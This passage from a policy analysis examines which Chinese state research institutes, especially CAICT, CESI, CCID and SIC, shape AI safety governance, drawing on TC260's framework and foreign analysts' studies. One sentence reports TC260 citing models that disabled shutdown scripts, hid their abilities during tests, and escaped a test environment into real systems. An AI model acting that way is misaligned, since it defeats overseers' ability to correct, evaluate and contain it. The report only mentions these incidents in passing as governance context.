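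SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a notice from a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes the second version of the framework as similar in structure to the first but more detailed. The second version added principles for grading a system's risks by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. It also gave more space to open-source models, job losses, help with weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control.

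Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading, according to Sheehan and Singer. But CESI had already listed a proposed standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications that July. If the two are the same project, the framework was partly announcing work that standards experts were already planning. In that case, an institute that helps choose the standards may also have some influence on the framework.

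TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps three broad classes of risk: flaws in the technology itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society. The main change is the attention to AI agents, robots and automated cyberattacks, including an appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or escaped a test environment and broke into real computer systems. It still calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and supports sandboxes where companies can try new technology under supervision.

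Under the planned checks, companies will assess themselves, third parties will verify the results and regulators will carry out spot checks, an official at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). These checks go further than AIIA's current commitments. A guidance document cannot compel anyone to accept them, but in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng points out that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

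The four institutes' role in the framework is uncertain. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names only the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre as contributors, then refers to other unnamed institutions and companies. Sheehan and Singer write that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 include China's most influential government-adjacent technical organisations. CAICT and CESI would fit that description, but Sheehan and Singer don't name them. CESI has the strongest documented link to TC260 because it comes first on the January 2026 drafting list.

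### AI in government

SIC's best opportunity in AI safety is probably the government's own use of AI. SIC administers the network that public offices use to share data, and a badly secured model on that network could expose the records of many departments at once. In October 2025 the CAC and the NDRC issued guidelines for the use of large models in government. CAICT summarises their safety requirements as centralised, unified management combined with systematic technical protection.

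This approach suits a body with SIC's experience, since central management needs shared systems and someone to run them. It is unclear whether SIC helped to write the guidelines or is helping to carry them out. SIC could plausibly have contributed, because the NDRC helped to issue them, but the NDRC could also have turned to Huo's centre or to CCID, which had already worked on AI plans for the NDRC's high-technology department.

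## How foreign analysts judge the four institutes

Foreign analysts of Chinese AI policy write about CAICT much more than about the other three institutes. Of six studies published between October 2024 and 2026, five name CAICT, but none singles out SIC. Most of these studies looked for AI safety experts or for people foreign governments could talk to about AI. SIC, which forecasts the economy, was unlikely to turn up in either search.

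### Partners for talks on AI

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, the United States and China announced a government dialogue on AI. Sheehan wrote his guide to help American officials decide whom to ask to meet. He suggests the CAC for mandatory testing of models, the science ministry for the long-term direction of the technology, MIIT for industrial uses, and the NDRC for a broad conversation about AI policy.

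Sheehan also considers the NDRC a logical leader for the Chinese delegation, partly because of its political connections. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic issues with the United States, held the NDRC's top posts between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé now runs it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, He Lifeng's usual counterpart, seemed likely to lead the American side. These reasons concern the NDRC's leaders and its coordinating role, so Sheehan's high rating of the NDRC is weak evidence about its research institutes.

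The guide names CAICT among the bodies that do MIIT's technical work on AI. Sheehan's discussion of the NDRC covers the National Data Administration and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). His text does not mention SIC, CESI or CCID, but this is weak evidence against them because he calls his organisation charts simplified and incomplete and leaves a fuller account of MIIT for another time. He also warns that outsiders find China's internal politics very hard to understand, that parts of the guide are informed speculation, and that he has never arranged official talks himself.

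Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in October 2024 with the narrower aim of finding Chinese equivalents of the foreign AI safety institutes. They started with English-language writing on Chinese AI governance, including an earlier series by Sheehan. They then searched Google, the Chinese search engine Sogou and Chinese government websites for "AI safety" together with Chinese words for testing, standards and international cooperation. To qualify, a body needed close government links and had to work on technical research, standards or cooperation in AI safety.

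CAICT did all three, and Elmgren and Guest recommended it as one of the five most promising partners, mainly for talks about testing. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps sell a product. CAICT's influence over companies therefore comes from the market as well as from its ministry.

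Foreign analysts use CESI mainly as a source of information. Elmgren and Guest used its 2023 white paper to find the groups that had published AI safety standards, then assessed those groups, including TC260. This method credits the committee that publishes a standard and can miss the work of organising the drafting, which is much of what CESI does.

The search terms would also have missed SIC's 2020 guide to computing centres and any economic forecasts. Elmgren and Guest were looking specifically for work on AI safety, so SIC's absence suggests that it had done little public work on the subject by 2024, but is almost no guide to its influence on computing or economic planning.

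The IAPS study judged which Chinese bodies a foreign safety institute could reasonably work with, so its recommendations don't measure power. Elmgren and Guest thought the CAC was the agency most likely to block an unsafe model, but considered it an undesirable partner because of its role in censorship. They also considered Pengcheng Laboratory, which now runs the test platform for China's computing network, less suitable because of its military links.

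### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China launched its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris. Sheehan explains that the Biden administration had been preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes, and China did not want to be left out. Foreign contacts said China would need its own institute even to be considered. Parts of the Chinese bureaucracy then competed to control the new body, and the government eventually chose an association of existing organisations.

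*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. The paper draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. In June 2025 the association did not seem to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University.

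CAICT's membership did not surprise Singer and colleagues, since it was one of three members they named as having done substantial work on testing AI models. They called CCID "the most surprising participant" and saw little connection between it and AI. They suggested that CCID might have joined to provide administrative support, as it does for more than twenty other organisations, or to speak for industrial development in a group with many safety experts.

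CCID's AI work for the National People's Congress and the NDRC makes its membership much less surprising. Even if CCID overstates that work, it does more than Singer and colleagues describe. Experienced researchers with good access can evidently miss much of what a ministry institute does. The same could be true of SIC, which Singer and colleagues do not discuss.

The association's relationship with the government was also unclear in 2025. Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might be its supporting agency, which fits what Sheehan heard. Yet MIIT is the only ministry they mention when describing the kinds of organisation that belong to the association. If Sheehan's information is right, the NDRC can get advice on AI safety from MIIT's researchers, which would reduce its need for SIC. Neither study draws that conclusion about SIC.

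### CAICT as a go-between

The studies of possible partners show that CAICT is active, but give less detail on how it might change policy. In *Navigating the In-Between Space*, an article in *Global Policy*, Qiaochu Zhang (2025) offers an explanation based on the idea of a "community of practice", a group of people who develop shared methods and expectations by working on the same problems. Officials, companies and academics belong to different communities, so a think tank that works with all of them, which Zhang calls a "boundary broker", can carry ideas from one to another.

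Zhang applies the idea to CAICT and to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Both connect Chinese communities and, in some cases, foreign ones. Their influence takes subtly different forms because they are different kinds of organisation with different relationships with the government.

CAICT's industry alliance shows how such brokering can work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes alliance working groups in which government think tanks, universities and companies discuss policy. One group discussed legal scholars' draft of an AI law that would require safety assessments for "critical AI". Companies could raise objections there before the government committed to a text, and CAICT would hear them first.

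Zhang chose two institutions that were already prominent, so the article cannot show whether CAICT has more influence than a less visible institute. SIC also acted as a kind of go-between when it worked with the server maker Inspur on advice for city governments, although this applies Zhang's idea to SIC and is not one of Zhang's findings.

CAICT also has influence beyond its own ministry. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), a report written largely for European policymakers, notes that CAICT scholars sit on an expert committee on AI governance at the science ministry. This is better evidence of influence than frequent citation, because a second ministry has given CAICT's experts a formal role in its work.

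Qiao-Franco and van Beek also list the main institutions in Chinese debates on AI policy. The list includes CAICT, two national academies, two Tsinghua centres and two AI laboratories, but not SIC, CESI or CCID.

### What foreign analysts can see

The agreement about CAICT is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because several of them share people or sources. Elmgren and Guest wrote the IAPS study and, with a third author, the Carnegie paper on the association. The IAPS study built on Sheehan's earlier work, and Sheehan commented on drafts of both papers. Qiao-Franco and van Beek also cite him. The analysts may still be right about CAICT, but if one of them overlooked an institute, the others could easily have missed it too.

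China also has too many think tanks for anyone to follow closely. Grünberg and Stec counted more than 1,900 active ones. Analysts have to choose, and CAICT is an easy choice because it publishes reports regularly, runs public tests and works with well-known companies. Foreign researchers can read and translate what CAICT publishes, but they usually cannot see the forecasts SIC sends to NDRC officials or the comments leaders write on them.

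Commissioned research is similarly hard to see. Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain that the government often uses it to get comments on draft policies from research institutes and universities. They consider the behind-the-scenes work before a policy is approved critical to the result. An institute that worked mostly at this stage could have considerable influence but few foreign citations.

Another reason meetings with foreigners are a poor guide to influence is that, according to Sheehan, the Chinese experts best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to talk. Frequent citation and regular attendance at international events therefore show an institute's visibility more than its influence.

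CAICT may still be influential despite the bias. MIIT appears to use CAICT's industry estimates, and CESI is listed first on the AI security drafting list. These facts are more informative than citation counts because they connect an institute's work to something an official body published.

SIC appears in foreign sources on economic administration, which makes its absence from studies of AI safety less surprising. The US-China Business Council put it on a 2020 chart of the NDRC, and Brookings mentioned it in an account of Liu He's career. Neither assessed its work on AI.

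### The case that SIC's influence is mainly economic

Neither Sheehan nor the Carnegie and IAPS researchers say that SIC's influence on AI is mainly economic. The argument for that view has to be put together from what is known about SIC:

1. SIC's parent, the NDRC, plans the economy.
2. SIC's known AI work concerns computing infrastructure and industry.
3. SIC is not known to control any major AI test or standard.
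4. Any influence that SIC has on AI policy is therefore probably economic.

The first premise is true, but it supports the conclusion less strongly than it did before 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that the NDRC's rise as a coordinator of AI policy challenged the CAC's dominance. The NDRC is listed second among the signatories of AI rules, and signature order is one measure of an agency's influence in the Chinese system.

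Qiao-Franco and van Beek gave the NDRC less importance than Carnegie did. In April 2025, they discussed the CAC, the science ministry and MIIT first and placed the NDRC in a longer list of other ministries. They expected the science ministry and MIIT to gain influence as China concentrated on growth. Carnegie's account has held up better, since the State Council gave the NDRC overall coordination of AI Plus in August 2025.

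The NDRC's new role also makes it harder to separate economic influence from influence on regulation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NDRC has promoted "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluations", in which officials assess a new regulation's likely effects on the economy, particularly on business confidence. An economist could affect a rule about AI content or safety by showing that it would discourage investment. SIC's experience with economic models may suit it to this work, but Carnegie does not mention SIC in this connection, and there is no direct evidence that SIC assesses AI rules.

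The second premise is based on a small amount of public work, mainly the 2020 guide and comments by the head of SIC's computing economy division. It leaves out any role SIC may have in the government's own use of AI, and SIC's unpublished work might differ from its public work.

The third premise is the most secure because SIC could not easily hide a major test, which needs companies to take part, or a standard, which needs a committee and a published text. SIC could still contribute to a standard without leading it. The absence of a test or standard rules out only one way of gaining influence, and it does not show that SIC has gained influence in another way.

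The main gap in the argument is that its premises describe SIC's position and work but don't show that anyone acts on that work, which influence requires. The evidence supports a more cautious conclusion, that if SIC affects AI policy, it most likely does so through decisions about infrastructure, investment and industrial planning.

The NDRC's growing role could give SIC more opportunities of this kind. For example, officials will need a clear definition and regular data to measure progress towards the AI Plus target for smart devices and AI agents, and SIC has long collected data for planners. No analyst discussed here says SIC has received this task.

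SIC would also have to compete with other advisers, including the Innovation-Driven Development Center and CCID, to advise the NDRC on AI. So even if the NDRC needs more advice, it may not ask SIC for much of it.

The NDRC's position could weaken too. The Carnegie Endowment argues that China's leaders tend to loosen control over AI when they feel behind or the economy is weak, and to tighten it when they feel confident. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made them more confident, but the economy was still weak, and Carnegie did not name a leading agency for the period that followed. A return to tighter control would favour the CAC, which has its own technical bodies and is not known to rely on SIC.
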